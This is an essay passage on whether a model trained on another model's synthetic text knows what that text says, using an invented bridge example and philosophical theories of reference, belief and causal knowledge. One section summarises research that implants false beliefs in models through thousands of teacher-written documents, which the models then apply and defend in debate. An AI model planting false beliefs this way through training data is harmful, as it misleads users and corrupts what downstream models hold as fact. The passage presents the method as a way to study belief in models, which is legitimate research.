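# Whether a model trained on other models' outputs knows what those outputs say

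## How one model is trained on another's outputs, and what knowing requires

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of it, but developers now add large amounts of text that earlier language models produced, which changes where a model's facts come from. The earlier model is called the teacher model, and the later one, which trains on the teacher's outputs, is called the student model. Training data that a model produced is called synthetic data.

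People learn much of what they know from what others tell them, and philosophers have long argued about when a hearer comes to know what a speaker says. A student model's case is stranger because its facts come from another model that had no first-hand access to them, and the documents behind that model's text may no longer exist when the student's training starts. Does the student know those facts, or does it only output true sentences?

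In a made-up example, a bridge opens in 1874 and a newspaper reports it. Much later, a local history website repeats the date. A developer trains a teacher model on a web crawl that includes the history page. Then the website shuts down and the last copy of the newspaper is lost. The teacher writes an article about the town's bridges, another developer trains a student on the article, and nothing else in the student's training data mentions the bridge. Asked when the bridge opened, the student answers "1874". The sequence from the opening through the newspaper, the page, the teacher and the article to the student is a chain. The newspaper report is its source, meaning the human record from which the chain's information about the date first came.

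### Where the facts end up

Training works on tokens, which are words, numbers or fragments of either. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that splits long numbers into groups of three digits counted from the right, so "1874" becomes two tokens, "1" and "874".

At each position in a training text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the probability of a whole text x as the product of these steps:

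p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training raises this product for the texts in the corpus, which is equivalent to lowering the loss, −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Suppose the history page contains the words "the bridge opened in 1874" and the model had given "874" a probability of 0.01 at that point. The adjustment makes "874" a little more probable after the words before it and similar ones. After enough adjustments, the model may complete the sentence correctly and also answer a question about the bridge whose phrasing never occurred in training.

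Training does not put a copy of the page into the model. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models released a family of six models and much of their training data with *K2-Horizon* (2026), so the sizes can be compared. The largest model's weights take up 758 gigabytes. The released training data takes up 21.6 terabytes, about 28 times as much, even without the public datasets that the team used but did not redistribute.

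Memorized content probably fills only a fraction of the weights. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company PleIAs and several European universities, cites two estimates of how much a model can hold. Morris and colleagues got about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings, and Allen-Zhu and Li got about 2 bits using synthetic biographies and phone books. If those rates hold for a model of 375 billion parameters, it can memorize between 90 and 170 gigabytes, less than one per cent of the released data. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut the capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20, so whether a model learns the bridge's date depends partly on the unrelated text it trains on.

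So the date survives, if it does, as a tendency in the weights to produce one token rather than another. There is no entry for the bridge with a footnote beside it. (Many products let a model search the web while it answers, and then a document really is in its input. The bridge case concerns an answer that comes from the weights alone.)

### The routes from teacher to student

The most direct route is distillation. Xie and Hu use the word for any training of a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. Engineers often mean something narrower, in which the student has to match the teacher's probabilities and not just its words. After "the bridge opened in 1", suppose the teacher gives "874" a probability of 0.90, "873" a probability of 0.04 and "847" a probability of 0.02. The student's loss at that position is the gap between two distributions, commonly

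∑ᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary, p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. The sum is zero when the two match exactly. A student trained this way takes over the teacher's uncertainty along with its best guess, down to the small probability on the year with two digits swapped. It takes over no author, newspaper title or link, except so far as the teacher puts probability on those words as well. The method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which suits developers who own the teacher or can download it.

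Most synthetic data for pre-training, the long first stage of training, is plain text, and the important question is what the teacher had in its input while writing it. In from-memory generation, the teacher has only a request and writes from its trained weights alone. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, calls this the "generator-driven" approach. A well-known example is Cosmopedia, a public collection of over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that the model Mixtral wrote in response to prompts on a set list of topics.

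The article about the town's bridges is an example, since the teacher no longer has the page when it writes. The student's training data contains "1874" but not the probability of 0.90 that the teacher gave it. If the teacher had produced "1847" instead, the article would have stated that year just as confidently. Most of the page's wording is also lost, because the teacher's weights store tendencies and, apart from the occasional memorized passage, no text. The article can include an author's name, a publication date or a link only if the teacher can reproduce them from its weights, and a model can just as easily produce a reference to a newspaper that never existed. The DatologyAI Team counts hallucinated content, meaning statements a model has invented, among the faults of the approach.

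Training data can pass through more than one model. For *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team collected about 250 million mathematics problems and had one model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, then rewrote those solutions as study guides and dialogues totaling about 2 trillion tokens. The team did not check most of its synthetic data. It argues that a model learns from every token in a document, so an error such as "2+2=5" spoils one token while the thousands around it still teach something correct. That may well be right for teaching a model to reason, but it is less reassuring for the bridge, where the single token "874" contains nearly the whole fact.

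In source-in-view generation, by contrast, the teacher has the document in its input and rewrites it, for example as a list of questions and answers or in the tone of a textbook. The DatologyAI Team calls this "source rephrasing" and judged in 2025 that it had become the dominant method. The aim is to keep the facts and change the words. The rewriting system in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) goes further than most by rewarding the rewriting model for faithfulness to the original, to keep it from adding outside information. Developers describe asking for a particular format, tone and density of information. Bylines, publication dates and web addresses contribute to none of these, so they are likely to drop out unless the prompt asks for them, though none of the developers describes dropping them as a goal.

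*It's All Training* shows that a developer can train models entirely on generated text. The PleIAs researchers began with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, generated about a hundred questions from each segment, and had a model answer every question with the passage provided. They then trained their models on the resulting corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. In one of the tasks in the corpus, the answers cite the passages they draw on, so losing the source is a design choice rather than an unavoidable result of the method.

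Even a model that has the source document in view may not reproduce its content faithfully. For *K2-Horizon*, the team retrieved eight web documents for each of about 6 million questions and had GPT-OSS-120B write over a billion texts that drew on them. In one variant, the instructions also set the mood, the audience and the level of factuality, so the same document could yield a formal account for experts or a speculative text for children. The speculative text would be an unreliable source for facts such as a bridge's opening date.

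The two kinds of writing also require different things of the teacher. To write "1874" from memory, it needs the date in its weights, but with the page in view it only needs to copy the date. *BeyondWeb*, by the DatologyAI Team, found little benefit from using models larger than 3 billion parameters to rewrite text, and a better rewriting model did not predictably give better data. A teacher of that size, which is small by current standards, could turn the history page into a quiz without having any information about the bridge in its weights, before or after. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) studied the two kinds of text separately. It used one generator to produce both rephrased web pages and synthetic textbooks, then trained about 600 models, some on one kind alone and others on mixtures with natural text.

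The last route is unplanned, because developers gather training text by crawling the web, and models now write or edit a good deal of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 27.5 per cent among the least connected sites, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal pages, and 11.6 per cent among the most connected. A local history website belongs to the first group. The share of training tokens could be quite different from these shares of pages, because developers filter what they crawl.

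A web page that reaches the student this way comes with whatever the site put on it, which may well include a name, a date and links, but it usually has no sign that a model wrote it. Visokay and colleagues had to use statistical detectors to identify model-written text, then correct for the detectors' mistakes. A developer who trains on the page may therefore not know that there was a teacher, let alone which one.

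### How much synthetic data developers use

The *K2-Horizon* team's own pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Four of the six models trained on 22 trillion tokens each, and the largest on about 15 trillion. Sirovatka and colleagues report preparing over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, while curating a 20-trillion-token mix for the Trinity Large model. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from that mix. The ratio of 8 to 20 is only a rough guide to the synthetic share of the training data, because the number of tokens generated can differ from the number used in training.

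*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how Nvidia's engineers used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B to rewrite web pages of middling-to-high quality from 110 separate crawls. They ran five rewriting prompts over the pages and got 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nvidia released the data, and the K2 Team then included it among the public datasets in its own training mix. For a fact on one of those pages, the chain runs from a person's web page through Alibaba's model and Nvidia's dataset to a student model that a research institute trained, and nobody along the way needed to look at the fact.

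Offenhuber (2025) argues in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* that data can serve as evidence only if somebody can trace them back to their origin, whereas developers judge synthetic data by how well the next model performs. Offenhuber is writing about synthetic data in general, including faces and brain scans, and the point fits rewritten web pages less well than invented images, since the pages do have an origin. But it describes the developers' incentives accurately, because a link to the original page does little to raise a benchmark score.

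### What knowing requires

On the traditional analysis of knowledge, called the justified-true-belief account, a person S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. In the bridge case, p is true by stipulation, but it is not obvious that a language model believes anything, or what could count as its justification.

Belief, truth and justification together may not be enough for knowledge. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, without realizing it. His belief was true and he had good reasons for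 it, yet hardly anyone would say that he knew. Cases like this, in which a justified belief is true by luck and so isn't knowledge, are called Gettier cases. Some philosophers respond by adding a fourth condition, and others by replacing justification with something else. A student model's correct answer could also be lucky, even if it came from a respectable training process.

A second dispute, about justification, matters even more here. Internalists hold that the knower must be able to bring the grounds of the belief to mind and see that they support it. Externalists hold that the right connection between belief and fact is enough, even if the knower can't say anything about it. The causal theory of knowledge, for example, requires that connection to be an appropriate causal one.

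On the internalist view, it is hard to say that the student knows, because it no longer has the newspaper or the page and its weights contain no record of either. If a user asks how it knows, the student may well generate a plausible citation, but it can do that without having consulted the source. An internalist who denies that the student knows for this reason has to account for most adults, who can give the dates of a few famous events but have no idea where they learned them. For an externalist, the student may still know, depending on what actually happened along the chain, a good part of which researchers can measure.

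No single theory imposes all of the following conditions, but each has its defenders, and the student could fail any of them.

- The answer must be true, which in the example it is.
- The string "1874" must have content, so that the student's answer is about this bridge and that year.
- The student must believe the answer, or be in some state that plays the part of belief.
- The opening of the bridge must be causally connected, in an appropriate way, to the student's giving that answer.
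- Enough information must survive each copying to single out 1874 from the other years it might have been.
- The process behind the answer must be reliable, and the answer must not be right by luck.
- The teacher must itself have known the date, if hearers can gain knowledge only from speakers who have it.
- The student must have some access to the source, or to other grounds for the date, if the internalists are right.

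## Content and belief in the student model

The student can't know when the bridge opened unless its answer is about the bridge. The answer is a few tokens long, and the student has encountered the town only through words. What makes the answer about this bridge, rather than another bridge or nothing at all?

### How a name keeps its bearer

On an older view, a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke attacked this view in his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He pointed out that many people can say little more about Richard Feynman than that he was a physicist. Thousands of people fit that description, yet these speakers still refer to Feynman when they use his name. Kripke's explanation was that someone gives a thing its name and others pass the name on, forming a chain of speakers. A later speaker refers to the thing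 originally named, even if most of what the speaker believes about it is false. Kripke added that each speaker must intend to use the name as the person they heard it from did, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain.

Suppose the bridge is called Mill Bridge. On Kripke's account, the student can use the name to refer to the bridge without having a description that singles it out, as long as the name came from people who used it for that bridge and reached the student through the history page, the teacher and the article.

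Gareth Evans showed in 1973 that a name's referent can change along such a chain without anyone noticing. "Madagascar" was once, in a slightly different form, a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab sailors and applied the name to the island. He and the speakers who followed him met Kripke's condition, because each meant to use the name as earlier speakers had, but it came to refer to the island anyway. Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, which in this case became the island. Kripke accepted the example and answered that a settled practice of using the name for the island can override the older link.

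Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this tradition to language models. They grant that models seem poor candidates for reference, since they don't interact with the world as ordinary speakers do. But the strings that a model trains on have natural histories, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that these histories may be enough to connect the model's words to things. (Philosophers call this view externalism as well, though it concerns meaning, and someone could accept it while being an internalist about justification.)

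The obvious gap in the argument is Kripke's condition about intentions, since it is hard to find anything in a training run that looks like an intention to use "Mill Bridge" as the website used it. Training supplies a rough substitute, because the loss rises whenever the model's use of the name departs from the corpus. Some philosophers think no substitute is necessary. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) surveys the recent replies to skeptics and cites one by Pepp, who argues against focusing on intentions.

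### What a second model changes

If a name's history can carry its reference into one model, adding a second model shouldn't by itself break the connection. In source-in-view generation, the teacher copies the name from the page in front of it, which preserves the reference just as photocopying a page preserves what the page is about. From-memory generation is riskier because the teacher has to reproduce the name from its weights, along with whatever training has associated with it, and this can go wrong in at least three ways.

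Many towns have a Mill Bridge, and the teacher's article might place the bridge in this town but give another Mill Bridge's architect, length and date. The student's information about "Mill Bridge" would then come from two bridges. Kripke's account suggests that the name still refers to whichever bridge the article's use of it descends from, if there is a fact about that. On Evans's account, reference depends on which bridge supplied most of the information, and if the two contributed about equally, the name may refer to neither. This is similar to the Madagascar case, except that there is no sailor or explorer to ask what they meant.

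The teacher might also invent a bridge and write an article about it. A student trained on that article would use a name that refers to nothing, even if it described the bridge's arches fluently.

The last way is less obvious because it can happen even when every sentence on the original page was true. A rewriting model could replace "Mill Bridge" with "the town's oldest bridge" for variety. The name refers to Mill Bridge because of its history of use, but the description refers to whichever bridge in the town is oldest. If an older footbridge stands upstream, the rewritten sentence wrongly assigns Mill Bridge's date to the footbridge. Developers ask for this kind of rewording, so the chain of reference can break even in a pipeline that copies every number correctly.

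None of this happens in the example as given, where the teacher uses the name for the right bridge. If the teacher's words can refer to things, so can the student's.

### An octopus, a library and a class of texts

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It can't observe either island, but it becomes so good at predicting the messages that it cuts in and impersonates one of the correspondents. The octopus manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks, it can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus has access only to the form of language and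 that its replies aren't connected to what the islanders are discussing.

The student is worse off than the octopus because it learned partly from messages that another octopus wrote. If those messages have no content, copying them can't add any.

A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen can say that the octopus's words refer even though it lacks understanding, just as people who know almost nothing about Feynman can refer to him. That reply works for a single name, but everyone who borrows the name "Feynman" already has thousands of other words that they learned through contact with the things they name, while a text-trained model has borrowed its whole vocabulary. The disagreement is over whether words can still refer when all of them are borrowed, and neither the octopus nor the Feynman example settles it.

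It may help to separate the meaning of the sentence from the content of the student's internal state. Reynolds reports an argument by Grindrod that facts about linguistic practice can fix what a model's words mean even if the facts that would fix mental content do not. On that view, "Mill Bridge opened in 1874" is true of the bridge because English speakers use the words as they do, whatever is happening in the student. A user can check the sentence, rely on it or be misled by it.

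The psychologist Alison Gopnik has called language models a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea into a position they name bibliotechnism, the view that models process and retrieve human writing, and that their outputs mean something only because the writing did. They first defend it against the objection that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Starting with very simple models that count short sequences of words, they show how new text can still inherit its meaning from the inputs.

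They then raise a problem they find much harder, which is that a model can apparently use a new name for a new thing. Suppose a town asks a model to name a planned footbridge, and the model then uses that name in a draft of the opening speech. No earlier text used the name for that footbridge, so the model has no reference to inherit. Bibliotechnists can extend their account to cover such cases, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that the extended account is more complex and less predictive than the hypothesis that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions.

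Unlike such cases, the student's answer about Mill Bridge takes both the name and the date from the training text, so bibliotechnism can explain how the answer is about the bridge without assuming that the student has a mind.

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, denies that language models directly represent the world by means of language. He treats a language model as philosophers of science treat other models and asks what it is a model of. He answers that it is a model of a certain class of appropriate linguistic production, a class that the model's makers construct. Developers and users mostly use the model to generate fictitious members of that class, though people can take up these fictions and give them real effects. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) also concludes that models only model language, and gives this as the reason they are imperfect tools.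 But it holds that they model language itself, an answer Ruyant considers and rejects.

Ruyant's description fits synthetic data rather well. The K2 Team literally constructed a class of appropriate productions when it had a model write texts with a specified mood, audience and level of factuality. On Ruyant's view, the student's "1874" is an example of what a suitable answer would look like, and it becomes a claim about the bridge only when a person adopts it as one.

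The student's words could still refer. When an actor mentions Paris on stage, the name refers to Paris, even though the actor isn't telling the audience anything about the city. So Ruyant's argument would weaken the case for knowledge by casting doubt on belief rather than reference. If the student only ever produces specimens, it doesn't assert that the bridge opened in 1874, and there is less reason to think it believes that the bridge opened then.

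### Five definitions and what they ask of belief

A library can contain true sentences about Mill Bridge without believing them. Whether a student model is any different depends partly on what counts as belief, and theories of knowledge have different requirements. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five definitions from philosophy to language models. In its basic sense of belief, a model believes a proposition p if it assigns p high confidence relative to the alternatives. For the bridge, the model must assign much higher confidence to 1874 than to 1873, 1847 and the other candidates.

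- *True belief.* Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief, but he sets a high standard for belief. A guess doesn't count, because a belief has to belong to a system of beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into three conditions: the model believes p, it believes everything that follows logically from p, and it believes nothing that implies p is false.
- *Justified true belief.* Here the basic sense of belief is enough, but the model also needs a justification. Fierro and colleagues accept either sound reasoning that leads to p or a training document that states p unambiguously and to which researchers can attribute the belief.
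- *Knowledge as basic.* Timothy Williamson holds that philosophers can't analyze knowledge into belief plus other ingredients, and explains belief as something like an attempt at knowing. The version for models requires only that p be in the model's "knowledge bank", with no separate condition on belief.
- *Intellectual virtue.* On Linda Zagzebski's view, knowledge is belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue. The model must believe p in the basic sense, p must be true, and the cause of the belief must be an aim at truth and nothing else.
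- *Successful prediction.* Fierro and colleagues draw from J. L. Austin the idea that knowledge is belief that works out. This resembles the definition as true belief, except that the model only has to get the relevant consequences right, and only most of the time.

They tried some of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the definition of knowledge as true belief. It passed the definition as successful prediction, since mammals rarely lay eggs. When asked to explain its answer step by step, it also gave reasons good enough for justified true belief.

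The failure reflects a problem with the definition more than a problem with Llama. Most people would give the same four answers, and "mammals do not lay eggs" normally means that mammals in general don't, which allows for the platypus. Nobody meets the demand to believe every logical consequence either, because anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. A weaker requirement is reasonable. For example, a student that believes Mill Bridge opened in 1874 should also say that no train crossed it in 1860 and that it was 26 years old in 1900.

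Under the protocol for justified true belief, the teacher's article would apparently justify the student's answer, because it is a training document that states the date unambiguously, even though the teacher wrote it from memory and nobody checked it. The "knowledge bank" fits Williamson's view poorly, because he holds that nobody can know a falsehood, and a bank could store false entries as easily as true ones. Fierro and colleagues advise against using it, and knew of no one who had found such a component in a model. The virtue definition looks hardest for the student to meet, because training rewarded the student for predicting the article and would have done the same if the article had given the date as 1847 instead.

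Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The virtue definition was the most popular overall, with 62 per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists agreeing with it. When asked whether language models know things now, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31 per cent to 34. More of the computer scientists (55 per cent) than the philosophers (24 per cent) said that models could know things in theory. The answers date from 2024 and concern the models of that time.

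### Implanting a belief with model-written documents

Researchers have developed a way to give a model false beliefs so that they can test how it behaves when it is mistaken. In this method, called synthetic document finetuning, a teacher model writes thousands of documents that take an invented claim for granted, and a student model that has already had its main training then trains on them. This teacher–student chain is like the Mill Bridge one, except that it starts with a claim a researcher invented instead of the opening of the bridge.

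Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply the student comes to believe such claims. They wrote 24 false facts of four kinds. Some, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. Others were subtler technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two kinds were invented events set before and after the student's original training data ended. For each fact, a teacher wrote documents such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, then critiqued and revised them. The student, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, trained on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a special tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the student tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

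For comparison, the team tried two other methods. The first put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second, AlphaEdit, alters the weights associated with a fact.

The team first tested whether a model used a false claim when nobody asked about it directly. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Both the document-trained models and the prompted ones generally applied the false temperature in such tasks, but the models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

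Slocum and colleagues next challenged the models. In one test, the team told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained ones usually kept it, and some tried to convince the opposing model. The team also gave a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically before answering, which made almost no difference.

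The models were less consistent in treating the implausible facts as true. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as the error. It is hard to say what that model believed about gravity, and there may be no answer.

Finally, Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They trained the probes on general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. For most of the facts, the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The prompted models also passed this test, although they abandoned the claims in debate, so a probe result alone can't establish belief. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true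 facts in a smaller model and searched its activations for any single direction that would separate truths from implanted falsehoods. The search succeeded for most of the false facts but failed for all the invented events from after the training cutoff and for three of the five from before it.

Mill Bridge most resembles the facts that the probe couldn't detect, because the date is plausible and nothing else in the student's training data contradicts it. But *Believe It or Not* used 40,000 documents for each fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the same number and gives their average length as about 500 tokens, which comes to about 20 million tokens for each false fact. The student's training data had one article about the bridge among trillions of tokens. The experiments show that training on a teacher's text can produce a state that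 behaves very much like belief, but they give little reason to think that one article will do so.

They also show that this state is not evidence of knowledge. A model that has trained on enough documents about Roman concrete will use the false claim in its work, defend it in argument and represent it internally much as it represents truths. If the teacher had written 40,000 articles dating Mill Bridge to 1847, the student would presumably treat 1847 in the same way. Knowing something involves believing it, but so does being mistaken, so a test for belief should give the same result in both cases. Examining the student alone therefore won't show which case it is, at least for facts as plausible as this one.

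Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, extended the method by training a single model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag that stated the fact. They could then put a new claim in the tag, one the model had never trained on, and the model would often act as if it had already known it. They counted a response as belief if it followed the claim without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Under repeated challenge, these models were less likely to maintain the claim than models trained on that particular fact. These results should make one more cautious about the word "belief", because the state comes and goes with a line in the prompt, which is odd for a belief. Sutradhar and Roger say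 that by "believes" they mean "behaves as if it does".

### Recognizing a fact without being able to state it

A person who believes that Mill Bridge opened in 1874 can usually give the date when asked, agree when someone else gives it, and object if someone says 1847. A language model can have some of these abilities without the others.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call the difference between stating a fact and recognizing it the generation-verification gap. They invented 150 facts about entities that don't exist, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and used models to produce ten differently worded sentences for each. They then trained eight models on the sentences, two sizes from each of four families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. At intervals they asked each model to supply the answer, to say whether the correct answer was correct,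 and to say whether a wrong one was. They scored recognition as

½ P(accepts the correct answer) + ½ P(rejects the wrong answer)

so that a model that agreed with everything would get 0.5.

In every model family, models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one well above chance while they could still hardly ever produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, though not for the smallest Phi-4 model. When Davidson and colleagues then continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher point.

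If a student that saw the bridge's date in a single article learned it only partly, it would therefore most likely identify 1874 as correct and 1847 as doubtful when shown them, but be unable to produce either date unprompted. People often recognize dates they can't recall, and they usually get some credit for it, as in multiple-choice exams. But such a student couldn't write the date from memory, so it couldn't pass it on as the next teacher in the chain.

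The last phase of the experiment makes it harder to attribute beliefs to the models. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer, and trained the models on those. When asked to supply the answer, the models gave the new one. When asked whether each answer was correct, they answered yes to both the old and the new. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. Suppose a historian finds that Mill Bridge opened in 1876, and the student trains on articles with the new date. It may then answer "1876" when asked for the date but still accept 1874 as correct. The new articles don't mention that the old date was wrong, so training on them does little to make the model reject it.

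By the basic standard in *Defining Knowledge*, confidence relative to the alternatives, whether such a student believes that the bridge opened in 1876 would depend on how the question was asked. By the stricter standard, the student would not believe it, because 1874 and 1876 exclude each other. People also hold inconsistent beliefs, but they rarely accept two different dates for the same event a minute apart, and they tend to be embarrassed when they do.

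The gap also appears in much larger systems. Davidson and colleagues tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The more people had written about a kind of fact, the further back in time the models could both recognize and state it. The models never fully managed both for lottery numbers from any year. In how much has been written about it, a small town's bridge is probably closer to the lottery numbers than to the stock market.

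### The case that models have no beliefs

Some philosophers and computer scientists would say that all these tests measure the wrong thing. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes a model as repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text. After a question about who walked on the Moon, the likely next words are "Neil Armstrong". After a question about where Frodo went home to, they are "the Shire". The first answer is a fact about the physical world and the second is about a novel, but the model does the same thing in both cases. On this view, the student has no belief about Mill Bridge, only a tendency to put "874" after certain other tokens.

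The usual reply is that a correct description at one level doesn't rule out another at a higher level. A neuroscientist could describe a historian's answer as a pattern of firing cells, and the historian would still believe it. For those who follow Daniel Dennett, the question is whether attributing beliefs to a system explains and predicts what it does. Lederman and Mahowald's argument about new names depends on this view, called interpretationism, so it gives readers who wholly reject the view no reason to change their minds. They claim that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should count these cases as evidence that models have beliefs.

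A model could process both answers in the Frodo example in the same way and still register that one is fiction. Sutradhar and Roger tested for this more directly by asking models whether 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, were real or fictional. The original model separated them well. Models that had trained on documents about one false fact lost much of this ability, even though the documents had nothing to do with Hogwarts. So something in an ordinary model distinguishes the two kinds of answer, and training on a teacher's falsehoods can damage it. A skeptic could rightly say that this too is only a pattern in text, since people write differently about wizards and astronauts. But the same would be true of any evidence from a system that has learned only from text, so the skeptic needs to explain what would count as evidence.

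Another objection is that beliefs should respond to evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured how confident GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o said they were when given questions with various kinds of evidence. Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. On one set of science questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence rose from 0.85 to 0.94. But evidence about a different question lowered it to 0.71, when it should have made no difference. Both models are now old, and people don't reason perfectly about probability either, so the result counts against perfect rationality more than against belief.

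The philosopher Donald Davidson set a stricter requirement, arguing in the 1970s that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, which includes the idea that one might be wrong. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that models of that year often misapplied the concept. When users stated a false belief and then asked whether they held it, the 15 models correctly answered yes only 54 per cent of the time on average. Newer models may well do better. In any case, Davidson's requirement seems too strong, because it would also deny beliefs to dogs and very young children.

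The most serious remaining doubt is about role-play. A model can write as a physicist, a pirate or a flat-earther, and an answer given in one of these roles is weak evidence of what the model itself believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that implanted facts don't escape this problem, because researchers have to check for an implanted belief with the same methods as for any other. It also suggests that how much a belief varies with context probably depends more on its content than on where it came from. This helps with Mill Bridge, because a model often has occasion to write as someone who thinks the Earth is flat, but hardly ever as someone with unusual views on when a particular bridge opened. If the student gives 1874 in a quiz, in a timeline, in a sum about the bridge's age and in reply to a user who insists on 1847, no obvious role would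 explain all four answers.

Someone who still rejects the word "belief" can call this a stable internal state that represents a date and guides the student's output. The remaining conditions, the first of which concerns how the state came about, can apply under either name.

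## Causal connection between the fact and the student's answer

If the teacher had made up the date Mill Bridge opened and happened to be right, the student would have trained on the same article, ended up in the same state and given the same answer. The opening itself would have played no part in producing that answer. On the causal theory of knowledge, whether the student knows the date depends on whether the opening is causally connected to its answer.

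### Goldman's analysis

Alvin Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, proposed the theory to solve Gettier cases. In his example, Smith has very good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and well supported, yet he doesn't know it, and Goldman's explanation is that Brown's being in Barcelona played no part in causing the belief. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he could have known.

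The analysis is that S knows p if and only if the fact that p is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with S's belief that p. It covers only empirical facts. Goldman doesn't define "appropriate", but he lists the processes that qualify:

- perception
- memory
- a causal chain that the knower correctly reconstructs, by inferences that are each warranted
- combinations of these.

The fact can be a cause of the belief (Pattern 1), or the fact and the belief can have a common cause (Pattern 2). Goldman uses Pattern 2 to explain how someone can know about the future. For example, someone tells a friend on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and he goes. His intention causes both the trip and the friend's belief, so the friend can know about the trip beforehand. If the speaker instead changes his mind, and kidnappers then force him downtown on Monday at gunpoint, the friend's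 belief is still true, but the friend didn't know, because the intention didn't cause the trip.

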